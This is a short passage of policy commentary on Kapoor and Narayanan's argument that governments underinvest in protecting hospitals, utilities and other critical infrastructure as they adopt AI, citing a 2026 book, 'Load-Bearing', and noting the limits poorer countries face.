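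Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it, and their explanation applies well beyond the United States. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation among many offices, and brings little political reward. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that even in the United States, critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make that use safe. Poorer countries have fewer engineers to do this work, though they may also have fewer AI systems to protect.
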